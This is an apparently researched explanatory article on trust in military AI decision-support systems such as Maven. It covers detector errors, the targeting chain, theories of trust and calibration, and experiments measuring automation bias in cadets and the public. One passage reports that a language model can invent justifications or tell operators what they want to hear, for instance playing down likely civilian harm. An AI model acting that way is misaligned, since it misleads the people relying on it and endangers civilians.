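# Human trust in military AI decision-support systems and the role of operators

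## AI decision support in military headquarters and the people who work with it

An AI decision-support system is software that uses machine learning to sort information or recommend actions, which a person can accept or reject. Armed forces use such systems to pick out vehicles in drone video, rank possible targets, plan supply runs and draft reports. Decision-support programs date from the 1970s, according to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Saying "AI"*, and the early ones followed rules that people wrote. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It always returns the same answer for the same numbers, and anyone with the formula can check it. A machine-learning system derives its rules from large numbers of examples, and it is often hard to trace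 how it gets from input to output.

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, whereas with decision support a person stands between the output and the use of force. US policy makes the same distinction. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this a gap in their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*. They argue that a system that ranks the options has already shaped the decision before a person considers it. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the word "support" without assuming that the software always helps.

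### The Maven Smart System

The best-known system of this kind is the US armed forces' Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017. *Beyond Targeting*, by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recounts how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted the platform. The corps first experimented with it in August 2020, in a test that did not go especially well, but by 2022 had made it central to its targeting work.

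Drones and satellites had been collecting far more data than analysts could look at, and the data sat in systems that did not connect. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Maven puts the sources on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, and the number has grown since. The data include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, written documents, troop records and the state of supplies.

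The encyclopedia article *Project Maven* describes a screen on which yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark friendly forces or no-strike zones. A user can select a yellow box and ask for ways to strike the target. The software then proposes and ranks the available aircraft or other weapons, which the user can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. The same interface transmits the order and later shows pictures of the result.

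The number of people using Maven grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to figures from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The growth coincided with Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, in which Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands its order covers, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). NATO has its own version, which CSET's *Coalition Operations* describes as fully accredited within a year. Not all of these users work on targets. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among Maven's current uses.

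These figures measure reach and pace. So does the comparison that made Maven famous, in which about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. That comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it does not measure how often a yellow box was wrong.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were added later. Users can ask them questions in ordinary English and get a summary or a proposed course of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that they can also take in thousands of detections from the image models and find patterns across time. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes tools for querying uploaded documents and building assistants, as well as a library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. GZERO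 Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS also reports a fivefold gain, but takes it from an anonymous official in Manson's book, so it does little to confirm GZERO's figures.

Maven first used Claude, but the Pentagon dropped its maker, Anthropic, in 2026 after a dispute over contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In an October interview reported in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026), Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight ones, and that users who build applications choose among them. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of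 research and engineering, said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Michael was a party to the dispute, and users' preferences don't measure a model's accuracy. An operator's screen can stay the same when the model behind it changes, so experience with the old model may not apply to the new one.

### The people on and around the operations floor

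The operations floor is the room in a headquarters where staff follow events, share information and prepare decisions for the commander. Maven's map is one of the things they look at there.

The developer designs, trains or programs the system, and often works for a contractor, away from the operations floor. The Marine Corps describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated. The operator works with the system's outputs and accepts, rejects or passes them on. Operators hold a wide range of jobs, from the imagery analyst who confirms that a box on an image contains a tank to the targeting officer who proposes a strike on it. The commander makes the decision and is responsible for it.

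A mediating analyst, who knows data and machine learning, sometimes works between developers and operators and can talk to both. Mediating analysts are one kind of integrator, a term for anyone who fits a system into an organisation's existing work. The Marine Corps has ordered each command to name a lead for putting Maven into use. That lead is an integrator, whether or not they know machine learning. The 18th Airborne Corps went further and had operators and software engineers develop the system together. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend that other headquarters adopt or adapt this practice, supported by data and evaluation teams.

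### How an image detector learns, and how it errs

An image detector learns from training data, which for Maven included at least 4 million human-labeled pictures of military objects such as warships. During training, the software adjusts its internal numbers until its labels match the human ones as often as possible. It then applies what it has learned to new pictures. Nobody gives it a written definition of a tank, so if the training pictures show tanks mostly in desert, it may do badly with tanks in snow, and the operator may see no warning on the screen.

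The detector can miss an object that is there, or it can raise a false alarm by drawing a box around something else, such as a farm lorry that it labels as a missile launcher. Developers or users set a threshold score below which the software shows no box. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but causes more false alarms.

The detector gives each box a confidence score. A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being correct only if about 90 per cent of all boxes with that score are correct. Someone has to establish this by comparing boxes with what was actually there, in conditions like those in which the detector is being used.

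A detector's alerts are less reliable when the objects it looks for are rare. Suppose a detector scans 1,000 sites, of which 10 hold a launcher. It finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990 sites, which is about 50. The analyst now has about 59 flagged sites, and roughly five in six of them have no launcher.

### From satellite image to commander

Rosen and Anderson-Samways illustrate the path of a recommendation with an invented case in which analysts search for concealed enemy vehicles. Their example and the accounts of Maven by CSIS and by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco together give a fair picture of how one output moves through a headquarters, although headquarters differ in how they divide the posts.

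1. A satellite photographs a wood, and the image enters the system with the other feeds. The staff who direct the sensors decide what gets photographed, and they can ask for a second pass.

2. The detector draws a yellow box around a shape under the trees, labels it "vehicle" and attaches a score, say 0.85. Nobody on the floor has done anything yet. The influence at this point lies with the developers, who chose the training data, and with whoever set the threshold. Had the score fallen below it, there would have been no box for anyone to question.

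3. An imagery analyst reviews the label and can confirm it, correct it or throw it out. This is the point at which a person compares the word "vehicle" with the picture.

4. The software combines the detection with other material, in the invented case intercepted calls between enemy commanders and posts by civilians who have noticed troops nearby. The site becomes an entry in a ranked list, with its sources, a confidence level and an estimate of the harm to civilians. That confidence level concerns the whole entry and is a different number from the 0.85 on the box. The operator in charge of targeting can pick the entry, pass it over or send it back with a question.

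5. The operator asks for strike options, and the software pairs aircraft with munitions. News then comes in that the vehicles are about to move. The operator asks again, this time only for aircraft already in the area, and gets an option with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian harm. The operator can alter the conditions once more or drop the proposal.

6. A legal adviser, in US forces a military lawyer called a judge advocate, considers whether the target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The adviser can object or ask for better information, though the decision belongs to the commander.

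7. The commander approves, refuses or waits. On approval Maven can send the target data and the fire order straight to the artillery's own control system. Nobody has to retype coordinates, which removes a source of error and also one more occasion for somebody to notice that a coordinate looks odd.

Several people can stop a bad output, but they do not all see the same information. The legal adviser and the commander work mostly from the entry and its estimates, so a labelling error at step 3 looks to them like a sourced fact. Sankar rejects the idea that AI picks the targets and calls targeting a process, which fits the seven steps reasonably well. But this does not address Rosen and Anderson-Samways' objection, which is about what the person at the end of the process receives.

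Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If that person considered each strike in turn, they would have about 14 seconds for each. These figures come from a vendor, and other people would still review the plan, but they suggest how brief any one check could become.

### Why "AI" is too broad a name

This chain contains several kinds of software, so the question of whether an operator should trust "the AI" can't be answered without naming the system and its use. Wood and colleagues argue more generally that critics and enthusiasts tend to speak of military AI as one thing, while the systems under that name do different jobs and have different weaknesses, so an objection to one may not apply to another. Their examples from intelligence work include a platform that merges satellite, radar and text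 data and a face-recognition tool built on pictures scraped from the internet. They want researchers and policy-makers to name the system and its use each time.

An image detector fails by missing objects or raising false alarms, and it fails more often when the scene differs from its training data. Another CSET report, on the limits of decision support, lists such shifts in context first among its warnings. An operator can at least check a false alarm against the image.

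A planning tool can calculate correctly and still produce a bad plan if its inputs are bad. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Army units' reports of their remaining ammunition have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and a supply plan based on them will have the same gaps. The quality of a plan also depends on what the tool has to predict, and no amount of data can establish what the enemy intends. CSET distinguishes forecasts based on physical laws, such as the flight of a shell, from forecasts of what people will do, for which good models and direct observations are lacking.

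A chatbot can give a wrong answer in the same confident prose as a right one, and CSET warns that it can also make up a justification for it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that it may tell operators what they want to hear, for instance by playing down the likely harm to civilians. Their evidence comes from experiments with language models, not from a documented case in a headquarters. With a chatbot, there may be no picture to check the answer against, so the operator has to go back to the documents it is supposedly based on.

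Maven makes the advice of Wood and colleagues harder to follow because it joins all of these tools in one interface. CSIS describes a Palantir example in which detections from drone sensors went into a language-model assistant, which then suggested what to do next. If the detector mistakes a lorry for a launcher, the assistant will produce fluent suggestions for dealing with a launcher. To name the kind of system, an operator would have to know which component produced which part of the answer.

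## What it means to trust a system rather than rely on it

An operator who knows that an image detector drew the yellow box still has to decide whether to act on it. People usually call this a question of trust. In everyday speech, "trust" can mean an attitude, an action or a quality of the system, and people who argue about military AI often switch between these meanings.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

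*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people work with automatic systems, gives one of the most cited definitions of trust. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when that individual is uncertain and vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Under this definition, an analyst would not need to trust the detector if they could walk into the wood and look under the trees, or if a wrong label made no difference to them.

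Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to it. In Lee and See's model, trust is an attitude. Beliefs about a system shape that attitude, which shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust a planning tool but still work by hand because she has no time to set it up.

Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make it reasonable to trust a person or system. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can fail to notice these qualities in a system or credit it with ones it lacks.

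A person can rely on something without trusting it. Suppose a commander orders that all proposed targets go through a new system. A targeting officer who thinks its estimates are poor will still rely on it because of the order. The philosopher Annette Baier gives a civilian example in her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, where she imagines a local shop in which someone has poisoned some of the food. People may keep buying there because they have no choice, even though they no longer trust the shop.

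Operators can also reject a sound tool. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* made the opposite mistake. They did not step in when their automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

The number of Maven accounts therefore can't show how much its users trust it, or whether they should. Researchers also sometimes mistake use for trust. According to the US National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), many studies of system performance treat trust as reliance on another agent or compliance with it. Such a study would count the officer who uses a system under orders as trusting it.

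### The argument that nobody can trust a machine

Lee and See's definition allows for trust in machines, which some philosophers think is a mistake. The following version of their argument combines points from several writers.

1. Someone who trusts can suffer betrayal, whereas someone who merely relies on a thing can only suffer disappointment.
2. Only a party that can answer for its conduct can betray anyone.
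3. A machine cannot answer for its conduct.
4. "Trust in AI" is therefore reliance on a machine, together with trust in the people and institutions behind it.

The contrast between betrayal and disappointment comes from Baier. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will towards them. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their good will and accepting that they could do harm if they lost it.

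This is a demanding standard even for people. Baier remarks that she trusts her plumber, but an essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001) objects that she is mostly confident that bad work would have consequences, since she would complain and tell her neighbours not to hire him. In the same way, a targeting officer may count on an imagery analyst because the analyst is trained and could be disciplined, with good will mattering little. Trust and reliance are still different, but the difference no longer matches the one between people and machines, because headquarters staff often merely rely on one another.

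The parachute is an awkward case for the link between betrayal and responsibility, because "disappointment" seems too weak a word for a failure that kills the user. Barrett-Taylor and Byrne's *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, a NATO conference paper from the Alan Turing Institute in London, answers that the jumper relies on the parachute but trusts the people who made, maintain and packed it. This answer holds up when the cause of the failure changes. A packer who skipped a fold to get home early has betrayed the jumper. If the cloth had a flaw that no inspection could have found, the jumper still dies, but nobody has betrayed anyone. Betrayal depends on whether someone fell short of what they owed, not on the amount of harm.

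People also talk of trusting dogs and banks, which are not persons. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* replies that animals and institutions can at least respond to the trust people place in them, while narrow AI, meaning AI for limited tasks, cannot. Responding to trust is a weaker requirement than answering for one's conduct, which a dog hardly does. But an image detector doesn't meet even the weaker requirement, because it draws the same box whether or not anyone trusts it.

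Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that AI has no emotional states and that nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. In *AI & Global Governance* (2018), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that legal penalties deter people because people suffer when they lose liberty, property or status, and that nobody can currently build an AI system that such losses would sway in the same way. Bryson wrote this before chatbots apologised and promised to do better, but those promises probably change little, because nobody can punish a chatbot for breaking them. Barrett-Taylor suggests in a set of slides, *A Relational Approach to Human-AI Trust Building*, that only artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's, might count as a peer whom people could trust. However, greater ability would not by itself give a machine anything that a penalty could take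 away.

The argument's last step is the weakest, because even if a machine cannot be a party to trust, its user may not be trusting somebody else. An operator who has checked a detector's boxes against what was on the ground for six months may rely on that record alone, without thinking about the developers. Bryson wants less trust overall, and wants developers to keep logs, test and monitor their software, and pay for the damage it causes unless they can prove that they took proper care. Users would then know how likely the system is to do its task and whom to blame if it fails. Sutrop (2019), in *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, makes a more cautious claim than the argument does, that talk of trust in AI may really be about the people and institutions responsible for it.

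Few operators in a headquarters can build up their own record of how well a system performs, so they usually depend on the developers who chose the training images and the testers who reported the error rates. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) describes trust in AI as involving both reliance on the system and trust in its developers.

Soldiers' trust in a machine can depend on the people responsible for it. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reports that French Army parachute regiments lost confidence when the army brought in machines to pack their parachutes. The army helped to restore that confidence by making the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute picked at random from those the machine had packed. A single jump is almost useless as a test of the machine, because even if one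 parachute in a hundred were faulty, the supervisor would land safely 99 times out of 100. But it gave the person responsible for the machine the same stake as the soldiers, and a strong reason to look after it. The account comes from an interview with one retired colonel, so it illustrates the argument but is weak evidence for it.

### Locating trust in a network of people and things

Barrett-Taylor and Byrne build a research method on the parachute case. They treat any working system as an assemblage, the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's term for a temporary arrangement of people, machines, rules and beliefs that together produce an effect. They locate trust in particular relations within the arrangement and object to treating AI as a single actor that a user either trusts or doesn't.

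The researcher first gathers documents about a system and chooses one moment of its use. She lists everything involved in that moment, including beliefs that influenced the design, and draws how the parts connect. She then goes through the drawing with users, who correct it and point to the parts they trust, rely on or distrust. Finally, she writes up how the users' answers differ.

In the example of the box in the wood, an operator might say that she relies on the satellite feed, trusts the imagery analyst and distrusts whoever set the threshold. That gives the headquarters something to investigate, unlike "I don't trust the AI". Barrett-Taylor and Byrne accept that every such drawing reflects the viewpoint of the person who made it. Their paper sets out a plan for interviews in British defence to find out where operators place their trust, but it reports no results yet.

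### The reply from human-factors research

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, can accept most of the philosophers' argument and still study trust in machines. Lee and See agree that automation has no intentions of its own, though they add that it embodies those of its designers. Their claim is about users, who form an attitude towards a machine. Researchers can measure this attitude, and it helps to predict whether people will use the machine.

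Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could delegate to an automatic controller. Others could delegate to what they thought was another operator but was actually the same controller. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when people knew they were dealing with a machine. So trust seems to matter at least as much with machines as with humans, which is evidence against the idea that talk of trusting a machine is only a confusion of words.

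The experimenters' explanation still partly supports the philosophers' view. Participants may have felt solely responsible when they delegated to a machine, but felt that they shared responsibility when they delegated to a person. If so, they treated the machine as something that could not answer for the result.

Everett and colleagues distinguish whether a machine can take part in a trusting relationship from whether people treat it as if it could. They cite a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". *Keep Trusting* takes the middle position that trust in AI and trust between people share a core but are distinct. Durán and Pozzi write that this literature treats trust as reliance plus some extra factor. For Baier that factor is good will, which machines lack. Lee and See require only a favourable attitude under uncertainty, which people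 can have towards a machine.

The human-factors researchers' definition of trust is more useful for predicting what operators will do, while the philosophers' argument is more useful after something has gone wrong, because it directs attention to the people who could have prevented it. The philosophers' argument also reveals a danger in the attitude that human-factors researchers measure, since a user may feel a kind of confidence in a detector that makes sense only towards someone who cares about the outcome.

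### Five objects of trust in one detection

Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting automation into performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). Balis and O'Neill identify five "trust points" for military command. Like Lee and See, they leave out motive. They take trust in AI to mean having certain expectations of its performance. Each trust point raises different questions about the box labelled "vehicle", with its score of 0.85.

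| Object of trust | What it concerns | Questions about the box in the wood |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The purpose for which people use the AI | Should a detector propose targets in this operation at all? Do allies agree? |
| Data | The inputs | Did the training pictures show vehicles under trees? Could the enemy have planted a decoy? |
| Process | How the software and the people around it handle the data | Who set the threshold, and after what tests? |
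| Output | The result | How often are boxes with this score correct? Does the shape look like a vehicle? |
| Organisation | The structures and checks around the system | If the analyst rejects the box, does it disappear from the target list? |

On organisation, Balis and O'Neill focus mainly on how far armed forces will need to redesign their headquarters to get the most out of AI. They also ask for checks and balances, which are the part that matters for a single detection. On outputs, they note that staff can verify the physical position of forces more easily than an adversary's intentions, so the label "vehicle" is one of the easier outputs to check.

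Balis and O'Neill say that the five levels of trust multiply, so zero trust on one point makes overall trust zero. They give no scale, but if trust is scored from 0 to 1, an operator who puts hers at 0.9 on each point has an overall level of about 0.59. If she then learns that all the training pictures came from deserts and lowers her trust in the data to 0.3, the overall level falls to about 0.2, and even full trust in the organisation would not restore it.

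Multiplying the five factors works well as a warning against averaging away a serious doubt, but the arithmetic is doubtful because the factors are not independent. The operator's doubt about the desert pictures will also lower her trust in the output, so multiplication counts it twice. Balis and O'Neill themselves accept that rigorous testing might justify using an advanced system whose reasoning nobody can follow. That makes sense only if evidence about outputs can make up for ignorance about process, which strict multiplication hardly allows. The operator can also look at the image and see a lorry, which confirms that the box was right even though her distrust of the data was reasonable.

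### Whether transparency replaces trust

Official guidelines often recommend transparency as a way to build trust, but Karoline Reinhardt, who works on AI ethics, thinks they have the relation backwards. In her summary for IZEW, the ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, she writes that people often fall back on trust when a situation is too complex to understand or when understanding it would take too much effort. Transparency reduces uncertainty and so reduces the need for trust.

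Lee and See say that trust guides reliance when a full understanding is impractical. Suppose the operator receives a test report showing that boxes with a score of 0.85 were correct 85 per cent of the time in autumn woodland. She now needs less trust, because she no longer has to take the detector's general accuracy on trust. She still doesn't know whether a particular box is correct, and some of the trust she still needs is now in the people who ran the test and wrote the report rather than in the software.

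Barrett-Taylor and Byrne's answer to Reinhardt fits that second effect. They argue that opening up a system can make trust possible, because it shows users which people and institutions they depend on. This is compatible with Reinhardt's position, which is right about whatever the operator can check for herself. Barrett-Taylor and Byrne are right about the things she can't check, and in a busy headquarters that includes most things.

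Neither position implies that transparency will raise the trust that users report. According to Everett and colleagues, the evidence is mixed on whether interpretability, the ability to see how a model works, increases trust. Mixed results are unsurprising, since information can reveal faults as well as strengths. An operator who reads that the detector was never tested in woodland ought to trust it less, so a disclosure that lowers trust in this way has succeeded, unless its aim was to increase trust.

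### When organisations treat distrust as an obstacle

Armed forces and their suppliers often want operators to trust AI systems. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that the US military wanted intelligent machines to serve as trusted partners to their operators. Few of its research programmes on AI or autonomy studied trust directly, and the defence research community preferred to "build trust into the system" through features such as explainability and reliability. In May 2026, Henstock, head of data science at BAE Systems' digital business, wrote in the company article *Pioneering AI in defence* that trust, not the algorithm, is the biggest challenge in bringing AI into decision-making. BAE Systems sells to armed forces. Balis and O'Neill assume that armed forces can adopt AI effectively only if people at every level, from operators to the public, trust it.

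Reinhardt complains that AI guidelines in general take the side of whoever wants to win trust and give little thought to the person who has to decide whether to grant it, and the same complaint applies here. Barrett-Taylor and Byrne call this an instrumental view, in which trust is a means to efficiency and a user who withholds it is a problem to overcome. They argue that such a user has no real freedom to distrust. Krüger and Wilson (2022), in *The problem with trust*, make a similar charge about government and private services. They say that trust has become a commodity because providers need trusting users to harvest data on a large scale. A headquarters has different motives, mainly speed, but it too can come to value trust for its usefulness.

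The criticism applies more to how these organisations frame the problem than to what they propose. Konaev and colleagues warn that too much trust leads to overreliance, and Balis and O'Neill want to avoid a habit of "trust and forget". Henstock says developers must earn trust through realism and rigour. All of them would presumably accept the goal of calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well a system performs. Unjustified distrust also causes problems, as it did at the paper mills. The National Academies add that people may distrust an AI system because it draws on more information than they have, in which case the system may be right.

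The reason for the distrust matters, and a headquarters that sees distrust only as an obstacle is unlikely to ask for the reason. Suppose an officer rejects a supply plan because she knows that her battalion's ammunition reports are two weeks old. Training her to trust the software more would not update the reports. If someone asks her why she rejected the plan, the integrator learns what to fix. Barrett-Taylor and Byrne make the broader point that an organisation which ignores users' freedom to judge also loses the chance to improve the system from their experience. Surveys may not reveal these reasons. The National Academies cite evidence that distrust is a separate attitude, not just the low end of a trust scale, so a questionnaire that measures only trust could miss distrust.

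Some distrust has nothing to do with how well the software works. In her Tanner Lectures, Baier says to check first what enterprise the trust serves, because the members of a death squad may be entirely trustworthy towards one another. An operator could be satisfied with the data, the process and the output, and still object to what the strikes are for. This objection fits under deployment in Balis and O'Neill's scheme, where they say that individuals must be willing to work with AI in the role it has. But an operator who objects and is under orders to use the system will still appear in the usage figures as a user.

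## Too much trust and too little: experiments with soldiers and cadets

Researchers can tell whether people trust a system too much or too little only if they know which of its outputs were wrong. Headquarters staff often learn this late or never. In an experiment, the researcher decides in advance which advice will be wrong and can count how often people follow it. Several teams have done this with cadets and serving personnel, and some of their results seem to contradict each other.

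### Four outcomes for one piece of advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow it or reject it.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Possible algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Possible automation bias | Correct rejection |

Automation bias means following a system's advice despite having the means to see that it was wrong. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a system's advice because it comes from a machine, even when it is the better guide. The table marks both as "possible" because the outcome alone doesn't show whether the analyst could have caught the error, or why she rejected the advice. An analyst who accepts a false label on a badly blurred image may have had no way to notice the mistake. An analyst who rejects a correct label may just be sure of what she saw, rather than averse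 to machines.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Their rejection of good advice was algorithm aversion only if they would have believed a person who told them the same thing.

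Researchers also distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt. The table does not cover omissions. If a detector misses a launcher and draws no yellow box, the operator has no advice to follow or reject.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's performance in the current conditions, so a moderate level of trust is not necessarily calibrated. For example, an operator who accepts every second label regardless of the image has moderate but uncalibrated trust.

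### What calibration is worth

Suppose a detector labels 100 objects, of which 80 are in clear view and 20 are partly hidden by trees. The detector correctly labels 95 per cent of the clear objects and 60 per cent of the partly hidden ones. An operator working alone correctly labels 80 per cent of each.

| What the operator does | Right answers, 80 clear objects | Right answers, 20 obscured objects | Total |
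|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the detector | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Always follows it | 76 | 12 | 88 |
| Follows it only for clear objects | 76 | 16 | 92 |
| Follows it only for obscured objects | 64 | 12 | 76 |

The detector is right 88 per cent of the time overall, and the operator 80 per cent. If she knows only those two averages, she should always follow the detector. She gains the last four right answers only if someone has measured the detector's error rate separately for clear and obscured objects and told her the results.

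The bottom row is the worst of the four, although it may be the most tempting, because people want help most when they can't see well. This operator follows the detector 20 times in 100 and does worse than she would have without it. How often someone follows a system is therefore a poor measure of whether their trust is calibrated.

Even the operator who scores 92 accepts four wrong labels on clear objects. This is automation bias only if she could have spotted those errors in the image. If her mistakes and the detector's are unrelated, at least one of them will be right on about 97.6 of every 100 objects on average, so perfect checking of individual labels could add five or six correct answers to her score.

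### The nine-country study

The West Point experiment reused a task that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had given earlier to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants had to use the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's.

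After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with parts of the aircraft hidden. They first gave their own answer. An adviser then made a recommendation, and they could keep their answer or change it. The researchers varied three things at random:

- whether they described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst;
- whether they described it as extensively tested and trained for the task, or as still in testing and training;
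- whether the recommendation was right.

In some rounds no recommendation came, and the first answer stood.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They gave each person one score for knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. Among people with the lowest scores, the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent. It rose to 25 per cent as scores increased and then fell to 16 per cent at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject are overconfident about it.

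The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. People who switch more often may benefit from it, so the curve measures reliance and shows automation bias only indirectly. The fall at the upper end is also based on few people. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was 0.86, and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly.

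People switched most often when the adviser was described as a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was described as still in testing, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than an untrained person.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains future army officers. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's points. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country study who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

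The cadets scored about twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI and were more sceptical of its accuracy. On whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, disagreement exceeded agreement by 7 percentage points among the cadets, while agreement exceeded disagreement by 27 points among the public. Yet the two groups had almost the same overall trust in AI, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1.

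#### What made cadets change their answers

Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was described as an AI (6.5 per cent) or a human (6.1 per cent) made hardly any difference. Members of the public changed their answers more often, and both descriptions barely affected them. They switched in 11.7 per cent of rounds with well-tested advisers and 11.4 per cent with those still in testing, and in 12.1 per cent with AI advisers and 11.1 per cent with human ones.

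These figures come from the text of the paper. Its summary tables give overall switching rates roughly twice as high, at 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain why the two sets differ. Both sets show cadets switching much less than the public, but only the lower set has a breakdown by type of adviser. The percentages from the nine-country study are in line with the higher set, so comparing them with the cadets' 8.5 per cent would be a mistake.

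Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to testing as a sign of calibration. The response was sensible, since participants knew little else about the adviser. But the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, regardless of the description, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which any vendor can make. The experiment doesn't show whether their trust would follow a system's actual performance.

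#### How often bad advice succeeded

Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets changed to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and members of the public in 143 of 1,592 (9 per cent).

Those percentages understate the problem, because the totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44 per cent of the rounds, would produce about 519 rounds with advice, almost exactly the total they report. Their later statistical model uses only rounds with wrong advice and estimates rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, with 95 per cent confidence intervals (4.4 to 12.1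 and 15.0 to 21.3) that don't overlap. By either measure, cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public.

The experiment is good evidence about automation bias in this task but much weaker evidence about algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and they conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. However, they count advice as followed only if participants changed their answer. If the AI was right in about half of the 516 rounds, the cadets' 229 "rejections" would mean they refused nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, in many of these rounds the cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first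 answer.

#### Whether training explains the difference

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this training probably helps, though they say they can't prove it. Their model gives the idea little support, because neither participants' background in AI nor their attitude to it predicted errors once the model controlled for their group. This isn't decisive, since the model tests for a straight-line effect and would tend to miss a curve that rises and then falls, like the one in the nine-country study.

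Cadets were also better at identifying aircraft. In the practice rounds they got 77 per cent right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, even from an adviser they know little about. But cadets still made fewer errors after the model adjusted for practice scores, so skill at the task probably isn't the whole explanation. Selection and motivation remain possible causes, since the academy chooses its students and they expect to use such systems in their careers.

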